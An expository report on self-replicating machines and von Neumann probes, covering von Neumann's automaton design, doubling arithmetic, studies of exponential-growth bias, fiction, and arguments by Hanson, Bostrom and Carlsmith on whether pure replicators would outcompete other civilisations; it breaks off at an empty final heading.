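# Self-replicating machines as a catastrophic risk: the fear of von Neumann replicators and whether they would outlast more sophisticated civilisations

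## What a self-replicating machine is

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, makes working copies of itself from materials and energy in its surroundings. Bacteria do this, but nobody has yet built a machine that can do it from raw materials. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949, and engineers and physicists have since proposed replicators for industry on the Moon, molecular-scale manufacturing and exploring the Galaxy. If every copy makes more copies, the population grows exponentially, which makes the idea both attractive and alarming. One small factory could in principle turn a planet, or many planets, into copies of itself. Among people who take that possibility seriously, some expect machines that only multiply to crowd out everything else, while others expect civilisations with wider abilities to hold them off or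 outgrow them.

### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann began with two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that a maker must always be more complicated than its product, because it needs both a full description of the product and the equipment to build it. Yet organisms produce others as complicated as themselves, and over the history of life they have produced far more complicated ones. He discussed this contradiction in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), a book that Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death.

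He asked his audience to imagine a large container in which simple parts float about in practically unlimited numbers: girders, switches, a "muscle" that contracts, something that can make or break a connection. A dozen or so kinds are enough. An automaton (roughly, a machine that runs by itself) floats among them, catches pieces that bump into it, identifies them and joins them up. The self-reproducing automaton has four components:

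- A constructor, A. Give it a description φ(X) of any machine X, and it gathers parts and builds X.
- A copier, B. Give it any description, and it makes a duplicate.
- A controller, C, which switches A and B on in the right order, attaches the duplicate description to the newly built machine and cuts the pair loose.
- The description itself, φ(A + B + C), which lists the steps for building the other three. Physically it is a chain of rigid pieces with or without side branches, and it works like a punched tape.

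The easiest version to follow is in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), which von Neumann presented at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948. None of the three parts, A, B and C, can reproduce alone. Together, they start with a description of A + B + C, and C has A build a second A + B + C from it. The new machine still lacks a description, so C has B copy the original, inserts the copy and releases the finished machine, which can then repeat the process. The definition isn't circular, because von Neumann defined A, B and C to work for any machine X and only then chose X to be A + B + C.

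The machine has to use its description twice, first as instructions to interpret and then as a string of marks to copy without interpreting. Moshe Sipper and James Reggia, in Scientific American's *Go Forth and Replicate*, compare the difficulty to that of an architect who must draw a perfect blueprint of her own studio. The blueprint is part of the studio, so it has to include a small blueprint, which has to include a smaller one, without end. Von Neumann's solution, in this analogy, was to leave the blueprint out of the drawing. The builders follow the blueprint to put up the studio, including its photocopier, then photocopy the blueprint and leave the copy inside. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, points out that living cells also use their description in both ways, since ribosomes translate genes into proteins and polymerases copy the DNA without decoding it. Von Neumann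 devised his scheme before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

(A machine could in theory dispense with the description and copy itself by inspection, piece by piece. Von Neumann considered this and thought it harder. The parts of a working machine connect in every direction, so the copier would struggle to keep track of which ones it had already dealt with, whereas it can go along a chain link by link.)

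In the 1949 lectures, B turns the description into two copies. A uses up one while building the offspring, which leaves with the other, so the parent has no description and cannot reproduce again. A line of such machines would gain one member per generation, and only the newest could reproduce. Burks proposed having B make three copies instead, so that parent and offspring each end up with one and the population can double.

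Because the description is separate from the machinery, offspring inherit changes to the description but not damage to the parent's parts. A damaged girder may make a machine break down, but it leaves the description intact. If a mark in the description changes, the parent builds its offspring to the altered plan, and B copies the altered marks for the offspring to pass on. Most such errors end the lineage, because a mistake in the passage that specifies A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce. But von Neumann also let the description cover an extra device, D, which plays no part in copying. An error there turns D into a different device, D′, and the offspring reproduces normally and makes D′ from then on. Von Neumann thought heritable change so central that he proposed making it part of the definition of self-reproduction, which would exclude growing crystals. Once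 copies vary, pass on their variations and multiply at different rates, natural selection can act on them.

The device D corresponds to a payload, which is anything an expanding agent carries or does that serves an aim other than expansion. A telescope on a probe is a payload, and so is a city. In von Neumann's scheme, the payload is the only part that a line of machines can lose and still keep copying itself, and a machine without it has less to build. Much of the case for pure replicators rests on this asymmetry.

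Von Neumann suspected that machines below some threshold of complexity can only make things simpler than themselves, while those above it can make their equals or betters. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. For his detailed design, he replaced the container with a cellular automaton, a grid of squares in which each square changes state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early designs, the machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares, and the first implementation, a simplified one, came only in 1995. Copying alone takes far fewer squares. In 1984 Christopher Langton got a loop of 86 to replicate by dropping the requirement that the constructor be able to build anything whatever. The extra parts in von Neumann's machine make it more general,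 so it can also follow its tape to make machines quite unlike itself, some of which may reproduce in turn (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

### What a physical replicator needs

Von Neumann told the Illinois audience that by starting from ready-made parts, "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", and possibly the more important half. He also postponed the question of fuel, thinking he might add a battery to the list of parts later. His basic machine cannot repair itself, so damage from outside could easily stop it.

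A replicator in the real world needs every element in its design, in a form it can extract, and energy to dig, refine, shape and move these materials. It also needs instructions for building a copy and enough control to carry them out where conditions differ from the plan. The hardest requirement is that it must make all its own parts, along with the tools that make the parts and the tools that make those tools. Engineers call this closure, and they call any component that still has to come from outside a "vitamin". A lunar factory that made its own frames and motors but took its microchips from Earth would stop multiplying when the deliveries stopped, so people could use its dependence on vitamins to control it.

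Eliminating the last few imported parts, or "vitamins", may be the hardest step. Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, argues that trying to close the last 1% could create more gaps than it fills, because the equipment for making one difficult part may contain new difficult parts. He was writing about replicators made of diamond-like carbon, and he conceded that nobody has a good theory of how complicated a fully closed system must be. Bacteria prove that closure is possible for chemistry in water, but we can't infer from them how large the smallest closed system of mines, smelters and chip plants would be.

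### From factory to star probe

The interstellar version grew out of an argument about extraterrestrials. Michael Hart argued that if other civilisations existed, they should have spread through the Galaxy long ago. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes how the physicist Frank Tipler pressed this argument further using von Neumann's work. A civilisation can launch a few machines that build copies of themselves on arrival and send the copies on, rather than launching a ship to every star itself. Such spacecraft are now called von Neumann probes. Leonard Ornstein explained in a 1982 letter to *Physics Today* that replacing settlers with machines avoids both the settlers' fragility and the expense of keeping them alive.

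Most of a self-replicating interstellar probe would be a factory. In a design that Robert Freitas published in 1980, the ship delivers a seed factory of about 443 tons to its destination. The factory spends 500 years multiplying its own capacity, and the resulting industrial complex then builds the next probes. Copying therefore happens both among factories within a planetary system and among probes between the stars, and the two can have very different speeds.

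### Three kinds of replicator

The description so far leaves open whether a replicator's design can change and whether anyone controls it. Both would greatly affect what kind of opponent it would be.

A fixed-design replicator copies one design exactly and cannot improve it. Sipper and two colleagues made a simple one in 1996, a loop in a cellular automaton that can run any program while it replicates. Each loop passes the program unchanged to its offspring, so all the loops carry out the same instructions. A von Neumann probe would be a fixed-design replicator if its description were protected against errors well enough that the millionth copy matched the first. Every copy would then share any weakness found in one.

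An evolving replicator makes copies that vary through heritable errors, so selection can change the design. Bacteria are a familiar example. Hui-Hsien Chou and Reggia produced a cruder one in 1997 by scattering random components over a grid. Small loops formed, began to replicate and destroyed one another in collisions. Over time, the loops grew larger and evolved as the debris triggered mutations. A population like this can produce solutions that no one designed, even though it has no foresight.

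A strategic replicator, which some authors call a "locust", is an intelligent agent whose only final aim is to expand or multiply. No example exists, but one would be a spacefaring artificial mind that studies physics, improves its engines and keeps treaties as long as they benefit it, all to make more copies of itself later. From a distance, it might be hard to distinguish from a civilisation with other aims.

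*From Idea to Reality* uses a related classification. Its standard-replicators only copy themselves, its evo-replicators can evolve, and its maker-replicators can also manufacture other things. Von Neumann's machine is an evolvable maker, so it belongs with the evolving replicators in this report's classification. The paper's classification has no separate class for agents that plan, which is the class most likely to matter in a contest between replicators and civilisations.

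A replicator can change from one kind to another. A fixed design that starts passing on copying errors becomes an evolving one, and evolution has produced intelligence at least once. The distinctions still matter because an argument that works against one kind can fail against another. The objection that a replicator could never adapt to a new defence is fair for a fixed design, but not for a strategic replicator, which could devise a countermeasure.

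### The arithmetic of doubling

Suppose each machine takes a time T to make one copy, and every copy sets to work at once. The population then doubles in each interval T, which is why T is the doubling time. Starting from a single machine, the number after a time t is

N = 2^(t/T)

The best-known example comes from Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of manufacturing with molecular machines in 1986; Freitas and Merkle reprint the passage. He imagined a replicator of a billion atoms that can place a million atoms each second, and so copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If every copy also replicates, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours and reaches about 69 billion. The original working alone would have made 36 copies in that time. Drexler added that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day, which is consistent with the weight of a billion carbon atoms, about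 2 × 10^-14 grams. At that weight, a tonne of replicators takes a little over 65 doublings, or about 18 hours.

The second case uses the formula in reverse, to find the number of doublings from the final mass. If the first machine weighs 1,000 tonnes (10^9 grams), the copies would together weigh as much as all the stars in the Galaxy after about 117 doublings. This assumes that the stars weigh 2 × 10^44 grams (about a hundred billion suns), which is the mass of 2 × 10^35 machines, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 117. The size of the first machine makes little difference, because one a thousand times lighter would need only ten more doublings.

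How long 117 doublings take depends on the doubling time, T. With Drexler's 1,000 seconds, they would take about 33 hours, which is absurd because light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the Galaxy. For probes, T has to include the journey between stars. Centauri Dreams reports a calculation by the physicist Gregory Matloff that allows 500,000 years per doubling. After 18 million years, the probes would have doubled 36 times and would occupy 68.7 billion star systems. Matloff calls this only an approximation, since some systems will be unsuitable and some close encounters between stars will repeat earlier ones. Even so, 18 million years is a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.

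Drexler's calculation and the one for the Galaxy's stars both assume that materials and energy never run short, every copy works, no machine has to wait or travel for ore, and nobody tries to stop the machines.

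## Why self-copying machines frighten people

Runaway copying frightens people in a way that an asteroid doesn't, though any disaster that destroyed a planet would be terrible. Exponential arithmetic alone doesn't explain the difference. Some reasons concern the machine itself. Its growth looks harmless until very late, nobody can bargain with it, it harms people without meaning to, and it has no obvious stopping point. It leaves behind endless copies that most people would consider worthless. Other reasons concern how people judge growth and unfamiliar dangers, which can make a threat seem smaller as well as larger.

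### What is alarming about the machine

A population that keeps doubling may be noticed late, because it occupies less than a thousandth of the available space ten doublings before it fills it. Drexler's molecular replicators would complete those ten doublings in under three hours. Matloff's star probes, at 500,000 years per doubling, would take five million years, which gives anyone in their path a long time to notice. The risk of noticing too late is therefore a good reason to fear replicators only if they double quickly.

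Fixed-design and evolving replicators pose a real problem because they can't negotiate and don't respond to threats. But a machine that can't negotiate can't deceive anyone either, and a defence that works once against a fixed design should keep working. A strategic replicator could both negotiate and deceive.

Indifference is less clearly a reason for fear. An indifferent machine would harm people only if it used something they need or if they got in its way, whereas a malicious one would seek them out. Replicators that use asteroids as raw material might leave the Earth alone for a long time, but they would have no reason to spare people once the asteroids ran out.

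Unlike a fire, a replicator that can travel may find more fuel when it runs out. Its builders could limit how many times it copies itself, though. A biologist commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) pointed out that many cells in the body can divide only about 40 times, which caps the descendants of one cell at roughly a trillion. A counter in a replicator's description could impose a similar limit as long as every copy were exact. But if replicators evolved, a copy with a broken counter would leave more descendants than its neighbours, much as a cancer cell does. The fear that copying has no natural end is therefore strongest for replicators that evolve or that were built without a limit.

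The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in Centauri Dreams, wrote in the 1960s of a "cancer of purposeless technological exploitation" that might be visible among the stars. "Purposeless" is a value judgement that best fits a machine with no payload and no mind. If the copies could think and feel, some people would hesitate to call a galaxy full of them worthless, though they might still regret what it had replaced.

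### How badly people extrapolate growth

Experiments suggest that people underestimate exponential growth, so the fear of replicators cannot easily be dismissed as the result of exaggerating it. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and asked them to estimate intuitively its value five years later. If the pattern continued, the answer would be about 22,000. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half the correct value. Across the various tests, it was not unusual for two-thirds to give less than a tenth of it. Explaining exponential growth to them did not improve their answers.

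Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, sum up such errors in a formula. Suppose a series really grows by a factor of e^b at each step. People continue it as if the factor were

αe^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is typically below 0.2. In other words, they do multiply at each step, but by far too little. For a population that doubles at each step, taking α as 1 and β as 0.2 gives an imagined growth factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Over the 36 doublings in Drexler's example, someone making this error would expect about 150 replicators, when the true number is 69 billion. (The formula describes much shorter extrapolations, so this only illustrates the size of the error.)

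The 1975 experiment isn't reliable evidence by itself. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged it "seriously flawed" and complained that researchers were increasingly citing it without checking it. But many other experiments have found the same bias. Teichman and Zamir (2022) reviewed them in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* and considered the evidence robust across settings and populations.

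During the COVID-19 pandemic, psychologists could test the bias on a real replicator as it spread. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with American participants in the second half of March 2020. In one, people estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They imagined the growth as nearly a straight line, so they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

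In another of these studies, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then forecast the number 15 days ahead. Some participants had to work through each three-day step first. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who forecast only the final number, and they were more supportive of social distancing and a lockdown. Both groups had the same information, so the difference came from working through the steps.

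In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers graphs of the first 20 days of imaginary outbreaks and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The correct answers ranged from 2,000 to 10,000. People underestimated most when the graph had a linear scale that ran up to 10,000, as it would if it also had to fit a more advanced outbreak, which made the early growth look almost flat. They did much better with a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth looks close to a straight line. The growth of a small population of replicators would also look flat on a linear scale large enough for a planet full of them.

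Knowing about the bias doesn't prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) found that 83% of participants in one version of their experiment, and 91% in another, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but the participants underestimated it too. Their errors shrank when the spread was described by its doubling time instead of its daily growth rate. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, people judged the process considerably better when they saw a quantity that shrank as the growth went on, although even then only about a quarter of those who worked from numbers got it right. For replicators, that quantity would be the amount of untouched material remaining per machine.

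These results suggest that most people would underestimate a real population of replicators while it was still small enough to stop. But fear of replicators can also rest on an overestimate, because someone who has learned the doubling formula may apply it past the point where materials or energy run out, as in the calculation that replicators would fill the Galaxy in 33 hours. The experiments scored people against curves that were still rising steeply, so they provide little evidence of how well people can tell where growth will stop.

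### Dread, unfamiliarity and what people say they fear

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) helps explain why something that has never hurt anyone can still cause fear. Slovic, a psychologist, drew on studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities, such as how voluntary, familiar and deadly they were. The ratings tended to vary together. Two factors accounted for most of the variation, and nuclear power scored high on both. The first, "dread risk", combines a feeling of no control with the potential for catastrophe and deadly consequences. The second, "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their harm.

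The public's sense of risk followed dread most closely, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted governments to reduce and regulate it. Experts' ratings mostly followed annual deaths. When Slovic compared rankings of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

Slovic did not ask about self-replicating machines, but they would presumably score high on almost every trait that makes up the two factors. They are new, capable of killing everyone and, in the version people fear, out of control. That explains the fear but doesn't show whether it is justified. Annual deaths can't show this either, because the count for replicators would stay at zero until the first disaster. People could also dread the idea of replicators and still react too late to real ones, because dread depends on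 the kind of hazard, while the growth bias affects how people read the numbers.

This fear may also be less common than its place in fiction suggests. For *Public perceptions about nanotechnology* (2004), Cobb and Macoubrie surveyed 1,536 American adults by telephone. A public controversy over nanotechnology was under way, and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of predatory nano-robots, had come out in 2002. Asked which of five possible risks was the most important to avoid, about 12% of respondents chose the uncontrolled spread of self-replicating robots, compared with 32% for the loss of privacy to tiny surveillance devices and 24% for an arms race.

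More than 80% of the respondents had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so many were probably reacting to a phrase they had just heard. A forced choice also doesn't show how worried each person was, since someone might fear the robots and still put privacy first. The survey is more than twenty years old, and it covered tiny robots on Earth, not interstellar probes. Still, it is evidence against the idea that runaway replicators were a leading public worry, even when they were in the news.

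### The fear in fiction

Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, persuaded by a treatise arguing that machines were evolving much faster than living things and would one day displace humanity. Machines need people to reproduce, but the treatise compares them to red clover, which needs bumblebees to reproduce and still has a reproductive system. Butler's contribution is the idea that machines could form an evolving population long before they could copy themselves unaided. People could stop such machines from reproducing by withholding their help, but by the time anyone thought of doing so, they might depend on the machines too much.

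In Philip K. Dick's "Autofac" (1955), automated factories built to supply people during a war keep running afterwards, using up scarce resources while the survivors try to regain control. Near the end, the characters find a factory shooting out pellets. As Centauri Dreams recounts, each pellet holds microscopic machinery that starts building a replica of the factory, and one character wonders whether some pellets are fast enough to leave the Earth. The factories carry out their original instructions long after anyone wants them to, without malice, which makes the story an early picture of machines that are indifferent to people and copy themselves endlessly.

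In Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, which began in 1963, an extinct people called the Builders made self-replicating war machines to exterminate an enemy. The machines succeeded, then killed the Builders and set out to destroy all other life. They can plan and recruit human collaborators, but they are not strictly strategic replicators, because they multiply in order to kill. Saberhagen adds to the fear of self-copying machines the fear of a weapon that outlasts its war and bears malice towards all life. People often win in the stories, through traits that had seemed like weaknesses.

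Stanisław Lem's *The Invincible* (1964) comes closest to the argument about pure replicators. A starship's crew land on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to their sister ship, and meet clouds of metal devices the size of flies. One scientist proposes that robots from an alien vessel were stranded there millions of years ago and competed for energy and materials. On this theory, the large, clever machines died out, and the survivors were tiny and almost mindless but could gather into a swarm when threatened. The swarm wipes people's memories with magnetic fields and deranges the expedition's most powerful robot, which the crew then have to destroy. Lem's new idea is that selection might favour simple machines over sophisticated ones without anyone planning or directing it.

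Saberhagen and Lem, writing at almost the same time, reached opposite conclusions about whether intelligence defeats numbers. Neither story is evidence of what would happen, because a novelist can choose the winner. Lem at least describes a mechanism that can be checked, though it has limits, since his swarm rules one planet and has never left it.

### Doing harm without winning

Replicators can destroy the civilisation that built them even if they don't outlast more sophisticated ones. Saberhagen's Builders die whether or not the Berserkers eventually lose. The biologist who commented on Centauri Dreams gave an example from viruses that infect bacteria. In nature, such a virus may leave some bacteria alive and mark them as off limits to others of its kind. A defective strain that doesn't do this kills the entire culture and then faces extinction itself.

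Only the fear of a universe full of worthless copies depends on replicators prevailing on a large scale. The lack of any natural end to their copying also matters most if nothing else stops them. But their unnoticed growth, their indifference and the impossibility of bargaining with them could each contribute to the death of the civilisation that built them, even if the machines broke down a century later. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned against building self-replicating probes partly because of the danger to the builders.

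The difference between long-term survival and immediate danger matters most for fixed-design replicators. Because they cannot adapt, they may be the likeliest to lose a long contest, but they could still harm people who have not yet invented a defence. The makers' safety depends on finding and deploying a countermeasure before the machines become too numerous to stop. Slow probes, by contrast, could fill the Galaxy over millions of years, and so win in the long run, without ever harming the people who launched them.

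## The case that pure replicators would take over

People who expect pure replicators to take over usually argue that if an empty star belongs to whoever reaches it first, the outer edge of an expansion will gradually fill with settlers who spend as little as possible on anything except reaching the next star, whatever the people who launched the expansion intended. This process is called frontier selection. A broader argument is that competition of any kind gradually eliminates whatever doesn't help a competitor survive and multiply. In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith added that some competitors might want nothing except growth, in which case nobody could bargain with them.

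### Hanson's race to the next star

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled an expansion through space long after it began. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", typically a star, and grows into a colony. The colony eventually launches more seeds, most of which break down or hit dust on the way. Whoever lands first at an empty oasis keeps it. The seeds are effectively von Neumann probes, although Hanson assumes that the colonists can plan.

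What must be true of the colonists at the very front? Call the distance from one colony to the next x, and the time from one landing to the next T, which includes both the stay at the oasis and the flight. The lineage then advances at an average speed of x/T. If G is the average number of seeds per colony that survive to found another, Hanson's condition for the front is

maximise x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

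This holds even if colonists don't want to go fast. Suppose each colony at the front typically left two surviving daughter colonies. Some lineage could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, leave fewer survivors as a result, and still not die out. It would pull ahead, and its descendants would become the new front. This process stops once colonies at the front average one surviving daughter each, because a lineage that launched even earlier or flew even further would eventually die out.

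For an example, take a colony that launches 1,000 seeds, and let the risk of destruction be the same for every light year travelled. The number of survivors then falls exponentially with distance:

survivors = 1,000 × e^(-x/λ)

Here λ is the mean free path, the average distance a seed covers before something destroys it. One survivor remains when x = λ ln 1,000, or about 6.9 mean free paths, so that is how far the front colonists fly. (This holds the number of seeds fixed. In the full model, colonists also choose how long to stay and how many seeds to build.)

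An example with invented figures shows why more cautious settlers fall behind the front of expansion. Suppose the mean free path is 10 light years, seeds travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and every colony takes 100 years to launch them.

| Length of each flight | Survivors per colony | Average speed of advance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 light years | 6.7 | 8.3% of light speed |
| 69 light years | 1 | 8.7% of light speed |
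| 80 light years | 0.34 | 8.9% of light speed, until the lineage dies out |

The lineage that flies 50 light years at a time multiplies almost sevenfold in each generation, yet after a million years its furthest colonies are about 4,000 light years behind the front. The faster lineage also settles the space in between, because in Hanson's model bad luck constantly makes some front colonists fall behind, and their numbers grow as they fall back.

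The same arithmetic shows how much a payload slows a lineage's expansion. Suppose a lineage keeps half its resources for cities or telescopes and launches 500 seeds instead of 1,000. Its seeds can fly only 6.2 mean free paths if one is to survive, and with the figures above its front advances about 1.4% more slowly. The slowdown is small because losses compound with distance, so the last few light years of each flight use up many seeds. Over a million years, the lineage would still fall about 1,200 light years behind. Selection against payloads at the frontier can therefore be weak in each generation and still determine which lineage holds the edge, if expansion continues long enough.

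The model also does not favour crude machines that take few resources to build. If the risk per light year is constant, making seeds twice as hard to destroy reduces the number needed to its square root. About 32 such seeds would be as effective as 1,000 ordinary ones, so it would be worth spending up to 32 times the resources on each. In Hanson's own example, a trillion plain seeds are worth a million seeds twice as penetrating, or a thousand twice as penetrating again. The winners at his frontier would be superb engineers who build only what gets them to the next star, very unlike the nearly mindless flies that inherit the planet in Lem's novel.

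Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they would rather chase the colonisation front than stay and build a lasting civilisation.

### What the race depends on

The model rests on four main assumptions, and each could fail.

- Nobody enforces property rights in empty stars. Hanson thinks enforcement would be especially difficult against seeds moving at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If settlers could reserve distant stars in advance, speed would gain them much less, and they could afford to carry payloads.
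- Colonists differ in what they value, or their values can change, and descendants tend to resemble their ancestors. If everyone wanted the same thing, selection would have nothing to work on. But too much change would also spoil the argument, since a fast lineage doesn't stay fast if its descendants lose interest in speed.
- Colonies can act on their own preferences. If a central government could make every colonist follow one plan, the expansion would be as slow or as careful as the plan required.
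- The expansion lasts for many generations before it meets another one or runs out of room. If it doesn't, the values of the founders matter more than anything selection does later.

In a later essay, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson explains when a government might lose control. While the home system is still growing richer and inventing things, it can send a stronger, more advanced force after any group that breaks away. Once growth and invention slow, the pursuers no longer have better technology, and they can't exceed the speed of light, so a group that is far enough away and moving fast enough has escaped for good. A civilisation that wants to prevent the race therefore has to organise itself before competitive interstellar travel begins, and stay organised until the danger of a breakaway has passed.

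The essay also refines the fourth assumption by ruling out seeds that can reliably cross a million light years in one voyage. With such seeds, a civilisation could claim an enormous region in a single generation, and selection would hardly get started. A large head start might have the same effect. According to *Space races* (Sandberg, 2018), when two groups of the same species race and can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. The winning group might not consist of pure replicators.

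How much the speeds can differ matters too. A commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an essay that generalises Hanson's idea, pointed out that with a good enough engine even a mildly expansionist civilisation would travel at close to the speed of light. Fanatical expansion would then gain very little extra speed. (Stops would still slow the front down, so the fanatics might save some time there.)

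Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that his package of assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now, but he doesn't claim that any of this is probable. He also declines to call the outcome a nightmare, because people born to a hard life on the frontier could still find it noble and happy.

### The front and the space behind it

Colonists who hold the front of a large expansion do not necessarily hold the region behind it, which makes up most of the volume. In 1998 Hanson expected few colonists to remain there, but his later essay describes how it could fill up again. Launching seeds might sometimes leave behind a little capital and a few colonists who give up on ever catching the front. They develop their own star and then send seeds to deserted ones nearby. Hanson assumes that taking a developed star requires far more resources than defending it,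 so these colonists can stay.

Competition at the colonisation front selects only weakly against leaving anyone behind, and those who stay do so in spite of that selection. Hanson therefore thinks the behaviour of those left behind could be more or less arbitrary, at least until local competition starts to shape it. Pure replicators might hold only a thin shell at the moving front, while the descendants of their stragglers use the interior for concerts, prisons or something nobody has thought of. This seriously qualifies the idea of a takeover, though the interior would still belong to lineages that had passed through the race, and anyone who had lost it early would own little.

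A slower wave could follow the first and use any resources that yield growth too slowly for the front colonists to have used. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so a second wave from the same origin at 79% of the speed would reach about half the volume in the same time. Hanson calls these slower waves perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis.

### Competition without a frontier

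Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that competition could remove most of what people value even where nobody is racing for the stars. He described two ways this might happen among minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. In one, they gradually hand over their mental work to specialised modules that do it more efficiently, until no conscious mind is left, though the whole system remains productive and intelligent. In the other, the minds stay conscious but lose their leisure, because those who work constantly can afford more copies than those who stop for music, games or friendship. Either result could come about without anyone wanting it, because each step gives an advantage to those who take it, and they eventually outnumber those who refuse.

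In Bostrom's scenarios, evolution continues to produce complex and intelligent forms, but their sophistication does not guarantee a worthwhile future. As a remedy, he proposes a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level that could prevent competition from selecting against the things people care about.

Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *The Universal Plot*, defines a "pure replicator" as an intelligence that doesn't care how good or bad conscious states feel, its own or anyone else's, and puts all its resources into surviving and reproducing. Suppose it needs a computer to steer a ship and can choose between a machine that suffers and a slightly slower one that doesn't. An altruist might accept the slower one, but the pure replicator compares only their performance, including how much time, space and energy they use. Because it chooses for efficiency alone, its choice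 can't be less efficient than the altruist's if both have the same options and judge them equally well.

From this Gómez-Emilsson concludes that, unless a singleton forms early, the default in the long run is a future populated only by pure replicators. That goes well beyond showing that they might have an advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how often kindness conflicts with efficiency, which he does not estimate. His argument also requires that altruism doesn't help anyone reproduce. Altruists who cooperate better than their rivals could gain more than they lose by being altruistic, although he worries that communities which reward altruism may become less efficient and lose to those that don't.

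Gómez-Emilsson has other reservations. Evolution has already found uses for pleasure and pain, and the most efficient minds may need one or both. In the luckiest case, blissful minds would also be the best at computing, so even a selfish replicator would produce them in great numbers. There may also be several stable ecosystems, not all of them bleak. He suspects that our genes are pure replicators, yet they produced animals that love and philosophise. If he is right, selection for copying alone has produced minds with other concerns at least once, although it might not do so again under different pressures.

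*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* expects selection within a civilisation to be much stronger than selection between civilisations, unless something fixes the civilisation's values early on, because there are many more competitors and many more rounds within a civilisation. In a discussion below the essay, a commenter objected that such selection requires many diverse agents competing over a long period, and that people now seeking power over advanced AI seem only somewhat more grasping than average. The character of these people is weak evidence either way, since no one has yet begun a space race of the relevant sort. When the commenter asked what could make the pressure stronger, the essay's writer imagined cautious expansionists who join a project run by reckless ones to make it safer. The cautious ones slow the project down, so the reckless ones push them out or they learn to keep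 quiet.

Another commenter suggested that a civilisation might have to do something it finds abhorrent to reach the highest level of technology. If the only route involved creating minds that suffer, civilisations that refused to take it would fall behind those that didn't object. Nobody knows how many routes there are, but if there are many, refusing one might only delay a civilisation.

The essay leaves open how much selection to expect, mainly because Carl Shulman replied that settlers with other aims could expand first and enjoy their resources later.

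### Carlsmith's locusts

Carlsmith looks for a competitor against whom that reply would fail. He first separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In an ordinary arms race, everyone would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. Hanson's race can have the same structure if all the settlers would rather go slowly and waste less. An agreement would leave everyone better off, so the difficulty is making one that people trust. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, because better technology may make commitments easier to verify and keep.

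A locust, in Carlsmith's version, values consumption itself rather than anything it could make with the resources. It would burn a whole galaxy to travel to the next one 1% faster. Everyone else would see this as a terrible waste, but the locust loses nothing it values. A machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips still needs matter to make them from, so it has a reason to avoid waste and could agree to a slower race. The locust has no such reason, so nobody can offer it a less wasteful race that it would prefer.

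Over a billion light years, at close to the speed of light, a 1% advantage in speed gives a lead of about ten million years. If the locusts and a rival started from the same place, the locusts would reach every distant galaxy first. The rival could match their speed by burning its own galaxies, but a frontier that moves 1% faster encloses only about 3% more space, and the rival would have destroyed nearly everything inside it that it had hoped to use. If it refused, it might lose the galaxies ahead. Having a payload could therefore become a real disadvantage, even for a civilisation as intelligent and patient as the locusts.

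Carlsmith says he is no expert on the physics that determines whether resources can be traded for speed in this way. Burning a galaxy might add no useful speed. He would also have less reason to worry if space war favours the defender, which one commenter on the talk considered about 80% likely.

He lists other handicaps that could matter even if nobody burns galaxies. A civilisation may refuse to lie or steal when its rival will do both. It may have to protect fragile biological people. It may devote a lot of resources to making sure its descendants keep its values, while its rival doesn't care what its own descendants want. Or it may stop to consider whether its strategy causes suffering and fall behind a rival that doesn't. A member of the audience observed that bad agents can have such handicaps too, so the list doesn't prove that good values lose on balance.

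If bargaining fails, the remaining option is to prevent locusts from arising or becoming strong. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of such prevention, and this frightens him. It could mean banning certain kinds of mind, or limiting reproduction, technology and settlement, and whoever enforced these limits might become a tyrant or halt all growth and discovery. He compares the policy to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

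### Carlsmith's doubts

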